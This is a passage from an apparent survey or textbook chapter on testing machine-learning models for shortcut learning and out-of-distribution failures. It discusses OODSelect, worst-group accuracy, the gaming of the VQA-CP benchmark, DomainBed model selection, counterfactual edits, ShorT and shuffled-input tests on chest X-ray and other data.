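| A | 70 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 15 | 65 |
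| C | 90 | 60 | 10 | 70 |

Overall, the models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. On the 30 images without the cue, the order reverses, and model C gets half as many right as model A.

In real data, researchers may not know which images lack the cue. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues introduce OODSelect, a method that searches for such images without any description of them. They first train 710 to 4,200 models on the same ID data, varying the network type, earlier training and settings. They measure each model's ID accuracy and record which OOD examples it gets right. They then search for the subset of OOD examples, of a chosen size, on which higher ID accuracy correlates most strongly with lower OOD accuracy.

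In symbols, let Z_ij be 1 if model i is right on example j and 0 otherwise, and let s_j be 1 if example j is in the subset and 0 otherwise. For a subset of S examples, model i has the accuracy

A_i(s) = (1/S) Σ_j Z_ij s_j.

The search looks for

min over s of corr(Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy), Φ⁻¹(A(s))), subject to Σ_j s_j = S,

where the correlation is taken across models. Trying every subset is impossible, so the researchers let each s_j take any value between 0 and 1, add the penalty λ(S − Σ_j s_j)², and improve the selection step by step with gradient descent. This usually leads to a good subset but does not guarantee the best one.

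### What the search found

For models that decide whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on all 71,433 OOD images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, more than three-quarters of them. In Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 on all 6,122 OOD images but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. In PACS, where the OOD images are sketches, the search found only a small subset with a negative correlation.

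The paper's detailed results also include rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models and are less sensitive to a few unusual ones.

| Dataset | OOD examples | Correlation on all | Subset size | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
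| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,000 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The correlation of −0.46 for chest X-rays is weaker than the −0.60 that the paper gives elsewhere for a subset of the same size. The finding doesn't depend on that size, since the correlation was −0.83 on a subset of 50,000. The evidence for Civil Comments is also strong. But the rank correlation is positive for PACS and the Camelyon17 hospital, so Salaudeen and colleagues overstate their case when they say that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged. They concede that a selection as small as the one from PACS may not be informative.

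In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. Those percentages match the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. At −0.3 the trend is weak, and ID accuracy accounts for only 9 percent of the variation between models, so the model with the best ID score need not be near the bottom.

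### What the controls rule out

OODSelect chooses examples to produce a negative correlation, so finding one is not surprising. The researchers therefore compared their subsets with random subsets of the same size. On 55,000 random chest X-rays, the correlation stayed at 0.84, so a smaller sample alone does not explain the reversal.

They also split the models into three groups, using 60 percent to choose the subset, 20 percent to select the best version of the search and the last 20 percent to measure the final correlation. The result is not due only to the particular models used in the search. In a stricter test on chest X-rays, the models in the search and the final test came from different families of networks. The correlation changed in strength but remained negative. Both tests use new models but the same images, so they do not show whether the pattern would hold for new patients.

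A third comparison, meant to check that OODSelect does not simply collect difficult or mislabelled examples, is less convincing. It used the examples that most models got wrong. For chest X-rays, the correlation on up to 1,000 of these examples was exactly 0, probably because hardly any model got any of them right, which leaves nothing to correlate. But on 7,500 it was −0.44, and for the Camelyon17 hospital it was −0.51 on just 500. Selecting for errors alone can therefore produce part of the effect.

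Wrong labels can produce a negative correlation without any shortcut. In a task with two classes, if all the labels on some images are reversed, a model that would have been right on 90 percent of them scores 10 percent, while a model that would have been right on 70 percent scores 30 percent. The better model has the lower score, so a search for negative correlations would pick out these images. Different labelling rules could have a similar effect, and the chest X-ray collections differ in their annotation guidelines. A model that has learned one collection's rules especially well may do worse on images that another collection labels by different rules.

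Even if a shortcut is responsible, the correlation doesn't identify it. In the chest X-ray subset, 68 percent of patients were in a category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, compared with 61 percent in the full set. The shares of some demographic groups and of patients with support devices also differed. These differences suggest where to look for a shortcut, but none of them shows what the models relied on. For Terra Incognita, the subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images left out tended to show bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. When the researchers used AI models to describe such differences, the results were inconsistent.

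The method also takes a lot of compute, since every new dataset requires training hundreds or thousands of models. Salaudeen and colleagues have published their subsets so that others can test models on them without repeating the search. In the conference version of their abstract, they softened the preprint's claim that the positive correlation "is often an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples, writing instead that it "can be" one. The evidence supports the later wording better.

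### Worst-group accuracy

When evaluators already know which groups of examples might cause trouble, they can use a much cheaper measure. They calculate a model's accuracy on each group separately and report the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (accuracy on g).

Zhang and colleagues use the same idea when they define a model's OOD risk as its highest expected error over all the distributions on which it should work.

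When a model separates waterbirds from landbirds, the groups could be the four combinations of bird and background. Suppose that 5 percent of the test images show waterbirds on land, and the model gets 40 percent of these right and 98 percent of the rest. Its average accuracy is about 95 percent, but its worst-group accuracy is 40 percent. Because the groups differ in a known way, the low score also suggests that the background is the problem. Groups based on hospital or region are less informative because they can differ in many ways at once.

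Worst-group accuracy can be computed for a single model, whereas OODSelect needs a large population of models. But worst-group accuracy requires a group label for every test example, and somebody has to think of the relevant groups first. Automated tools such as Slice Finder can search through many combinations of attributes, but only if those attributes were recorded.

Accuracy on the worst group is also unreliable when groups are small. Suppose a test has 20 groups of 50 images each, and a model's true accuracy is 80 percent on all of them. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 70 percent. Evaluators can avoid this error by finding the worst group on one set of data and measuring its accuracy on another.

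Even if a group's low score recurs on new data, it may have any of the causes that lowered scores on the new ImageNet images, such as harder examples or less reliable labels. Unequal performance also does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Researchers found one acne classifier to be unfair but detected no shortcut in it. To follow up the OODSelect result for the chest X-ray models, an evaluator could record which images in a new set show support devices or pleural conditions, have radiologists check the labels, and compare the models' accuracy on images with and without each feature.

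## Tuning models to an out-of-distribution test

A model's score on an OOD test can rise without the model getting any better at the task, because developers who know how the test differs from the training data can adapt the model to that difference. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that this had happened with VQA-CP, the standard OOD benchmark for answering questions about images. They call it an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

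### How VQA-CP changes the common answers

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "What color is the dog?", and usually picks an answer from a fixed list of a thousand or more. Ten people have answered each question, and the model gets full credit if at least three of them gave the same answer and partial credit if one or two did.

Some answers are easy to guess without the photograph. For example, the answer to most questions that begin "Is there a" is "yes". On VQA v2, a large dataset with an ID test, a model that was given only the questions scored 43 percent, while SAN, a widely used model that also received the photographs, scored 52 percent.

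In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) built VQA-CP ("changing priors") to stop models from scoring well by such guessing. They pooled the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and grouped them by opening words and answer, so that "What color is the" with the answer "white" formed one group and the same opening with "black" another. They then assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set. If "white" was a common answer to such questions in training, it would therefore be rare in the test, occurring only where the annotators had disagreed.

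The training and test sets contained the same kind of photographs, and 99 percent of the content words in the test questions also appeared in the training set. A model that could identify the dog's colour from the photograph should have done well. But SAN's score fell to 25 percent, and the question-only model's fell to 16 percent.

### Three practices that defeated the test

Over the next few years, scores on VQA-CP rose steadily. Teney, Kafle and colleagues examined the methods behind this rise and found that nearly all of them shared three practices to some degree.

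**Exploiting the known construction.** Agrawal and colleagues divided the groups in a way that roughly inverts answer frequencies between training and test, so an answer that is common after certain opening words in one is rare after them in the other. Most methods exploited this inversion, and some even used the question-type labels from which the split was made. A model should estimate P(A | Q, V), the probability of answer A given question Q and image V. Many of these methods in effect estimated P(A | Q, V, T, S), where T is the question type and S, which has no meaning outside the benchmark, indicates whether the question is in the training set or the test set.

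**Selecting models on the test set.** Developers normally use a model's score on a separate validation set to choose its settings and decide when to stop training. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so almost everyone used the test set. Developers who keep the settings that score best on it will tend to select models that favour answers less common in training, even if they don't intend to exploit how the test was built.

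To show that a method did not reduce in-distribution (ID) accuracy, researchers usually trained a second copy of the model on VQA v2 and tested it there. But VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar photographs that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. A method that suppresses common training answers has little to suppress in that data, so the copy scores well even if the model trained on VQA-CP has poor ID accuracy.

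### Guessing at random beats the published methods

The researchers built several models, none meant to be useful, to show how much these practices could achieve. One ignores the photograph and nearly all of the question. For each of 65 question types, it counts how often each answer occurs in training, then draws an answer at random, weighting each by the reciprocal of its count.

Suppose that "no" is the answer to 90 percent of the training questions of some type and 10 percent of the test questions of that type. A model that guesses in proportion to the training frequencies is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time on ID data and 18 percent of the time on the test. If the model instead weights its guesses by the reciprocals of those frequencies, it guesses "no" 10 percent of the time and is right 18 percent of the time on ID data and 82 percent on the test.

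The researchers also held out 8,000 of VQA-CP's training questions as an in-distribution (ID) test, so they could score the same trained model on both kinds of data. All scores are percentages.

| Model | ID, all questions | OOD, all questions | OOD, yes/no | OOD, number | OOD, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best published score in each column | Rarely reported | 52.01 | 72.78 | 31.12 | 47.24 |
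| Guesses by training frequency | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 |
| Guesses by inverted frequency | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary trained model | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| Same model, top answer masked | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
| Trained with random images (λ = 12) | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |

Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. It was almost never right on the other questions, which have far too many possible answers for guessing to work.

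Masking is just as crude. The researchers took an ordinary trained model and blocked its top-scoring answer to each question. This raised its OOD accuracy on yes/no questions from 43 to 82 percent but lowered its ID accuracy on all questions from about 65 to 31 percent. The two yes/no scores can add up to more than 100 percent because both "yes" and "no" can earn credit when the annotators disagreed. The researchers also followed the usual practice of reporting each version at the point in training where it did best on the test, which may have raised the scores further.

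The last model in the table resembles the published methods most closely. During training, it also sees each question with a randomly chosen photograph, and pays a penalty for giving the right answer any probability there:

total loss = loss on the real pairs + λ · Σ p(right answer | question, random image).

With λ set to 12, the model had the best overall OOD score in the comparison. Almost all of its gain over the ordinary model came from yes/no and number questions, and its ID accuracy was 10.5 points lower. If the researchers had measured the loss in accuracy only by retraining the model on VQA v2, they would have seen a drop of 2.7 points.

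These results show that a high overall score on VQA-CP is poor evidence that a model uses the picture. They do not prove that the published methods were worthless, because several of those methods scored above 45 percent on the "other" questions, which a model could not do by guessing.

The model trained with random images was meant to discredit the competition between methods, but Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *QIRL*, list it, with the same scores, among the competitors of their own method. Peng and Wei (2025), in *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation*, follow the earlier practices of choosing the best settings for their method by accuracy on VQA-CP and reporting in-distribution accuracy on VQA v2.

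### Choosing a model without seeing the shift

Users of VQA-CP did face a real difficulty, because they had to choose a value for λ and ID validation data contain no sign of the shift. When Teney, Kafle and colleagues trained the random-image model on "other" questions alone, its ID accuracy was highest, at 59.1 percent, with λ at 0. A developer who relied on ID data would therefore have turned the penalty off, and the model would have scored 46.0 percent on the OOD test. With λ at 4, it scored 48.0 percent. This small improvement appears to be genuine, but a developer could have detected it only by using the OOD data.

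A separate out-of-distribution validation set would stop developers from fitting their models to the particular test questions, but they would still learn from it what kind of shift to expect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls benchmarks for unfamiliar domains "contradictory", because anyone who evaluates a model on the new domain is already using that domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured how much the choice of validation data matters. Their testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. In each experiment, they held out one domain for testing and trained on the rest. For every method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings and picked the best combination in three ways. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for learning features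 on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Ordinary training, average of seven datasets | IRM, average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen examples from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
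| Examples from the hidden test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

On Colored MNIST, where colour is the shortcut, IRM beats ordinary training by almost 12 points if developers can use the test domain to choose settings, but has no advantage if they have only in-distribution validation data. A paper that does not state how the settings were chosen could report either result.

In the first version of their study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods and trained 45,900 networks. The published version covered 14 methods, and none beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under equal conditions. They concluded that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings, and that researchers should label any result that used the test domain to choose them.

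The near-tie is weaker evidence about shortcuts than it seems. Salaudeen and colleagues later found that models lose little by relying on shortcuts in most such datasets, and a method that removes a shortcut can't gain much on a test where the shortcut still works.

Leaving out one training domain at a time gave the lowest averages, even though it seems to be the closest imitation of testing on a new domain. For ordinary training, Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tried to improve on this method, using two image datasets to design a new selection rule. The rule keeps the 16 of 64 combinations of settings with the best ID validation scores. It then scores each by its average accuracy on left-out domains minus the standard deviation across those domains, and picks the highest. He then applied the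 rule, unchanged, to two datasets he had not used to design it.

Across 14 new test domains, the rule beat plain ID validation in five and lost in nine. The average gain was 0.1 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.7 to 1.0. In all 14 cases, the settings it picked had looked more robust on the training domains. The study used one small pre-trained network with short training runs, and the interval is consistent with a modest benefit. Still, the results suggest that developers may learn little about a new domain from the differences among the domains they already have.

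Researchers have not agreed on which data to use for tuning. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from sensor data, selects models mainly on validation data from the training domains and describes selection on the test domain as invalid for benchmarking. *PEER pressure* (2025) followed earlier work in tuning settings on the test data, although it also reports results with other validation sets. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) partly addresses the problem by testing on several domains at once. One choice of settings rarely suits all of them, so a developer gains less by tuning on the test data.

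### Repairing the test

Teney, Kafle and colleagues wanted to keep OOD testing and still considered VQA-CP useful. They asked researchers to score the same trained model on ID and OOD data, with the same settings, and to focus on the "other" questions, which are hard to game. They also wanted baselines tuned as carefully as new methods, and results averaged over several random seeds when improvements were small.

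They recommended that future benchmarks include several kinds of shift at several severities, from none to extreme, along with counterfactual examples. A single average would hide how results differ between these tests, so they suggested reporting results on several dimensions, for example in a radar plot.

Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built a benchmark along these lines, called VQA-VS. It has an ID validation set, an ID test and nine OOD tests, each aimed at a different cue or combination of cues. One cue is a keyword in the question, such as "banana", which goes with the answer "yellow", and another is an object in the picture. They followed *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?* (2020) in leaving the training frequencies as they were and collecting test questions whose right answer is rare for the cue, so the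 test frequencies are no longer a simple inverse of the training frequencies.

Methods that had shone on VQA-CP lost their lead. SSL, which also trains a model on mismatched questions and images, had beaten its base model by 16 points there. Its average on the nine new tests depended on how Si and colleagues selected the models:

| Data used to select the model | Base model | With SSL |
|---|---|---|
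| OOD test | 47.08 | 47.32 |
| OOD validation set | 46.96 | 47.22 |
| ID validation set | 46.80 | 45.62 |

SSL helps only if the developer uses out-of-distribution (OOD) data to select the model. Si and colleagues attribute SSL's inflated scores to such selection, but it accounts for less than two points here. Even with the most favourable selection, SSL gains only 0.2 points on these tests, so most of its 16-point lead probably came from how VQA-CP was built. By contrast, LXMERT, a model pre-trained on a large collection of images and text, beat the base model on all nine tests.

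VQA-VS has its own limits. Most of its nine tests share few questions, but 79 percent of the questions in the test for question types also appear in the test for objects. Questions with rare answers may also be harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

### Hidden and renewed tests

Another way to prevent tuning is to keep developers from seeing the test. Recent proposals of this kind mostly concern language models, whose training data may contain the test questions. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a system that generates questions from newly published papers and uses each set for only one round of evaluation. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) publishes the program that generates its test cases but not the random seed, so outsiders can inspect the method without seeing the cases.

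Neither approach would have prevented inverted guessing on VQA-CP. Developers can use this trick without seeing the test questions if they know that answers common in training are rare in the test set, and it would work equally well on a new test set built the same way. Scoring the same model on in-distribution (ID) data exposes the trick, even if the test set is public.

Hidden tests are more useful against selection on the test set, provided that developers can't repeatedly submit versions of a model and keep the best-scoring one. DomainBed's limit of 20 combinations of settings is a mild version of such a rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention adding random noise to each reported score, so that small differences between scores are less informative.

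Organisers could also conceal the kind of shift, but outsiders could not then check whether it penalises the shortcut. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a compromise for language models, in which developers commit to a final model before a sealed exam, and the organisers run every model in the same way and publish the exam afterwards. This approach might also work for OOD tests.

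## Testing directly for a suspected shortcut

Hiding a test from developers stops them from adapting to it, but the score still does not show which features a model uses. DeGrave and colleagues had to edit individual features of the X-rays to learn which ones their COVID-19 networks used. This kind of direct test removes, reverses or varies one suspected shortcut and measures the effect. Most such tests require the tester to suspect a particular shortcut in advance, so they miss shortcuts that nobody has thought of. An OOD test can reveal a failure that the tester did not expect, but it does not identify the cause.

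The main alternatives to OOD tests differ in what the tester needs and in what comes out.

| Method | What the tester needs | What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset test | ID test data and a rule for where the shortcut works | Scores the model separately where the shortcut works and where it fails | A gap in accuracy |
| Counterfactual edit | Test inputs and a way to add or remove the suspected feature | Changes only that feature | A change in the model's answers |
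| Contrast set | Test inputs and experts to edit them | Makes small edits that change the right answer | Accuracy on the edited inputs |
| Shortcut testing (ShorT) | Training data and a record of an attribute such as age | Trains many models that encode the attribute to different degrees | A correlation between encoding and unfairness |
| Shuffling | Training data | Trains a model on scrambled inputs | An estimate of accuracy elsewhere |
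| Low-capacity detector | Training data | Trains a very simple model | A warning if it does almost as well as a large one |
| Certified detector | A dataset and a suspected image property | Applies a network that recognises only that property | How well the property predicts the label |

### Subset tests

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about written passages, and the suspected shortcut is to choose the answer closest to the question's words. The shortcut gives the right answer to 800 of the questions. The scores, in percent, might look like this:

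| | Shortcut works (800 questions) | Shortcut fails (200 questions) | All questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 70 | 87.6 | 22 |
| Model B | 80 | 70 | 78.0 | 10 |
| People | 90 | 84 | 88.8 | 6 |

Across the full test, model A scores almost as well as people, but it does much worse on the 200 questions where the shortcut fails. The shortcut doesn't account for all of the 22-point drop, because people also find those questions somewhat harder. With so few questions, chance could also move the lower score by about 6 points in either direction.

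Model B has a smaller gap, but only because it does worse on the questions where the shortcut works. A developer who tried only to minimise the gap would choose model B and gain nothing.

*Think Twice*, whose method Štefánik and colleagues used to rank their ten models, deals with each of these problems. For every question, it computes a number that represents the suspected shortcut, such as the distance in words between the answer and the nearest question word. It then finds the threshold that splits the questions into the two groups with the largest gap. To allow for chance, it repeatedly draws 800 questions from each group and subtracts a high estimate for the worse group from a low estimate for the better one. It also reports accuracy on the worse group, so that a model like B is not mistaken for an improvement. To estimate how much of a gap comes from natural difficulty, it measures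 the same gaps for SQuAD's human annotators.

The paper describes its measure as a lower bound, since a better threshold might show a larger gap. But choosing the threshold with the largest gap can exaggerate the result if the tester uses the same questions to choose the threshold and measure the gap.

Subset tests and OOD tests can give conflicting results on whether a model has improved. In many of the paper's experiments, training methods designed to remove a shortcut reduced the gap but also lowered OOD accuracy. In other cases, a larger gap came with large gains in OOD accuracy. Shortcuts that the datasets share would explain both results.

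*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports a subset test for chest drains. The networks were trained to detect collapsed lungs on up to 24,000 images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Each test set had 300 images of patients with a collapsed lung and 300 images showing neither a collapsed lung nor a drain. The test sets differed only in the share of collapsed-lung images that showed a drain. The table gives the AUC of the networks trained on the most images.

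| Patients with a collapsed lung | CheXpert images | Images from another collection, NIH-CXR14 |
|---|---|---|
| All have a drain | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half have a drain | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None has a drain | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is about twice as large on the external images. If every patient with a collapsed lung in the external test had had a drain, the networks would have scored 0.81, the same as on the mixed internal test, and would have seemed to generalise well.

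None of these test sets includes a patient who has a drain but no collapsed lung, so they cannot show how often a drain causes a false alarm. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses test sets with equal numbers of images for each of the four combinations of drain and diagnosis. For the CheXpert images, a classifier supplied most of the drain labels, and the researchers kept only its most confident predictions. This reduces labelling errors but may leave out images in which a drain is hard to see.

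The main weakness of a subset test is that the two groups may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. Matching the groups for severity would help, but matching can only account for recorded differences.

### Counterfactual edits and contrast sets

Comparing two versions of the same image avoids most of this problem. The tester adds or removes only the suspected feature and checks how the model's output changes. In a widely used collection of skin images, coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* reports that inserting such a patch next to a malignant lesion could make a classifier label it benign. When the researchers painted over the patches in the training images, the classifier relied on them less.

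A pacemaker is harder to add or remove convincingly than a coloured patch. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* with a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise in small steps. They added some noise to an X-ray and had the model restore the image. At each step, a separate classifier that recognises pacemakers steered the image towards one with or without the device, and a mask confined the changes to a small region.

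To check the method, they paired an enlarged heart with pacemakers and a collapsed lung with drains. For each pair, they trained classifiers on data in which 100, 75 or 50 percent of the diseased patients had the device. At 50 percent, the device carried no information about the disease. They then edited test images and recorded how much each classifier's estimated probability of disease changed.

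| Device | Diseased training patients with it (percent) | Average size of the change | Average change after removal | Average change after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100 | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| Pacemaker | 75 | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Pacemaker | 50 | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Chest drain | 100 | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| Chest drain | 75 | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| Chest drain | 50 | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

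The changes grow with the strength of the planted correlation, as they should if the method works. But even for the classifier trained on balanced pacemaker data, the estimates changed by 0.12 on average. The edits raised some estimates of disease and lowered others, and these changes nearly cancelled out. A tester who saw only the 0.12 might report a shortcut where there was none, so it is useful to have a model trained on balanced data for comparison.

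The results for drains suggest that the test can also miss a model's reliance on a shortcut. When every diseased training patient had a drain, the classifier's AUC was 0.98 on similar data but only 0.65 on balanced data, so it clearly depended on drains or something associated with them. Yet removing a drain lowered its estimate by only 0.04. The edits may have left traces of the drain, or the classifier may have used other signs of treatment.

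The image generator can introduce errors. If it has learned that pacemakers and enlarged hearts go together, it may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker, and the prediction of the classifier being tested should then change. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the guiding classifier only on images of diseased patients and by masking, but found that some edits still changed more than the intended feature. A practical advantage of the test is that new images don't need diagnoses, because it compares the tested classifier's predictions with each other.

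A contrast set takes the opposite approach. Experts make small edits to ordinary test examples, changing the right answer but leaving most of each example intact. For instance, if a model has to judge whether "both dogs are asleep" describes a photograph, an expert might replace "asleep" with "awake". Cues such as the background and most of the wording stay the same, so a model that relies on them will tend to repeat its old answer, which is now wrong.

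*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) distinguishes these edits from adversarial examples, which change the model's answer even though the right answer stays the same. Experts write contrast sets without looking at any particular model's mistakes. This avoids the problem with ImageNet-A, whose makers selected images that one classifier got wrong.

The paper treats a model's score on a contrast set as an upper limit on how well the model follows the intended rule near the original examples. A model that handles every edit the experts wrote may still fail on one they did not think of. A failure shows that the model missed a relevant change but does not identify the cue it followed instead.

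Researchers who predict whether a drug acts on a given protein use a related design. *How Advanced Artificial Intelligence Technologies Shape Drug–Drug and Drug–Target Interaction Modeling* describes models that scored well by memorising how often particular drugs appeared in the data. To expose this, researchers built a test in which drug 1 acts on protein A but not B, while drug 2 acts on B but not A. A model that uses only the drug gives the same answer for both proteins, so it is right exactly half the time, as is a model that uses only the protein.

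### Shortcut testing when a feature is partly relevant

Edits and contrast sets work best when the suspected feature should have no influence. But age may be a legitimate input to a diagnostic model, so the tester has to find out whether the model uses it badly.

Testing a model in another population cannot settle whether it relies too much on a feature such as age, because its score also depends on how age and disease are related in each population. Suppose a model is trained on data from a hospital where a disease is strongly linked to age, then tested in a population where the link is weaker. Its accuracy may fall even if it gave age exactly the weight that the first hospital's data justified. If the link is equally strong in both places, a model that relies too much on age may do well in both.

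*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a shortcut differently, as an effect of an attribute such as age that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The paper's method, ShorT, varies how strongly a model encodes the attribute and checks whether unfairness varies with the strength of the encoding.

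They began with networks that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Each network turned the image into a set of features, which one output used to predict the disease and another used to predict the patient's age. During training, they strengthened, weakened or reversed the age output's influence on these shared features. Strengthening it made the features carry more information about age, and reversing it removed some of that information. They trained 125 networks on each dataset, using five random seeds for each of 25 settings.

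They then froze each network's features and trained a simple predictor to read the patient's age from them. The lower the predictor's average error, the more information about age the features contain. The average error was 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone. It was 11.9 years for networks trained only to detect effusion, so they had learned some information about age.

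To measure unfairness, the researchers estimated how the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with age. If s is the average size of the two slopes, then over Δa years performance changes by a factor of roughly

e^(s·Δa).

An s of 0 means no steady change with age, and an s of 0.01 means a change of about 10.5 percent per decade. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the age predictor's error and s, leaving out networks with an AUC below 0.8.

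For effusion, they repeated the analysis on two altered versions of the training data. In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. For the biased version, the researchers dropped older healthy patients and younger ill ones to widen the difference to 11 years. In the balanced version, the two groups were about the same age. They also tested for reliance on race in detecting an enlarged heart, and on age in recognising acne.

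| Task | Attribute | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | Age | −0.668 | Below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | Age | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.469 | Below 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The negative correlation for effusion indicates a shortcut. A larger error means the network encodes less information about age, so networks with less of this information were fairer. For race, the researchers measured encoding by how accurately a predictor could identify the patient's recorded race. Higher accuracy means more encoding, so a shortcut produces a positive correlation.

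The three effusion results follow the expected order. They also show that finding age in a network's features is weak evidence that the network misuses it. Among networks with an age error of about nine years, performance varied by an average of 1.6 percent per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and 47 percent for those trained on biased data. Both groups encoded age about equally well, but only the networks trained on biased data had learned a strong link between age and disease.

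The result for the original data is more open to dispute. Networks that encoded less age information were slightly fairer but performed worse overall. By the researchers' definition, age is a shortcut here only if that loss in performance is not considerable, and they let the user decide what counts as considerable. The result for race is clearer, because some networks were fairer than the ordinary model and performed just as well.

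The acne model was much less sensitive for older patients, with performance differing by up to 53 percent per decade. Because the correlation (−0.177) was not significant, Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the cause. They suggest that the condition may look different in some groups, or that labels or images may differ in quality. But the correlation is close to the −0.224 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and training more networks could make a correlation of that size significant. The acne result therefore does not rule out a shortcut.

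ShorT also needs a record of the attribute for every patient, and enough patients in each age range to measure fairness reliably. It shows whether a training method produces a shortcut, but not how much harm the shortcut does in a single trained model.

### Tests that need no outside data

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a test that a hospital can use when it has no external data and does not suspect a particular shortcut. They randomly rearrange the pixels of each X-ray, the time points of each heart recording, or the words and letters of each medical note, so doctors can no longer interpret the data. They then train and test a new model on the scrambled data. As in other partial-input tests, the model lacks the information it needs for the intended solution, so any success suggests that it is using other features,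 such as overall brightness, which may depend on the scanner.

They subtract this success from the ordinary score to predict the AUC at another site:

predicted AUC = ordinary AUC − (AUC on shuffled data − 0.5).

The 0.5 is the AUC of a random guess. They compared these predictions with the actual AUC for 11 combinations of training and external data. Four of these combinations show how the method can succeed and fail. Some predictions differ from the formula by 0.01 because of rounding.

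| Training data | External data | Ordinary AUC | Shuffled AUC | Predicted AUC | Actual AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays | CheXpert X-rays | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert X-rays | MIMIC-CXR X-rays | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | The researchers' own hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Heart recordings from Germany | Heart recordings from Russia | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

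Ong Ly and colleagues report that the ordinary score was too high by 20 points on average, and their prediction too low by 4. These averages let errors in opposite directions cancel. The average size of the error, calculated from the published figures, is about 5 points for the prediction and 17 for the ordinary score, so the prediction was still more accurate. However, predicting 0.70 every time would have been wrong by only about 6 points on average. Nobody could have known in advance to choose 0.70, and the method did give its five highest predictions to the five combinations with the highest actual scores. But 11 combinations are too few to show that it can reliably distinguish models that will generalize well from those that will not.

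The method can subtract real signs of disease along with the shortcut, as it probably did with the heart recordings. Shuffling destroys the shape of a heartbeat but keeps the range of voltages. One of the two conditions in this test was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often produces unusually high voltages. Consistent with this, a model trained on shuffled German recordings still reached 0.60 on shuffled Russian ones, the best result of its kind in the study.

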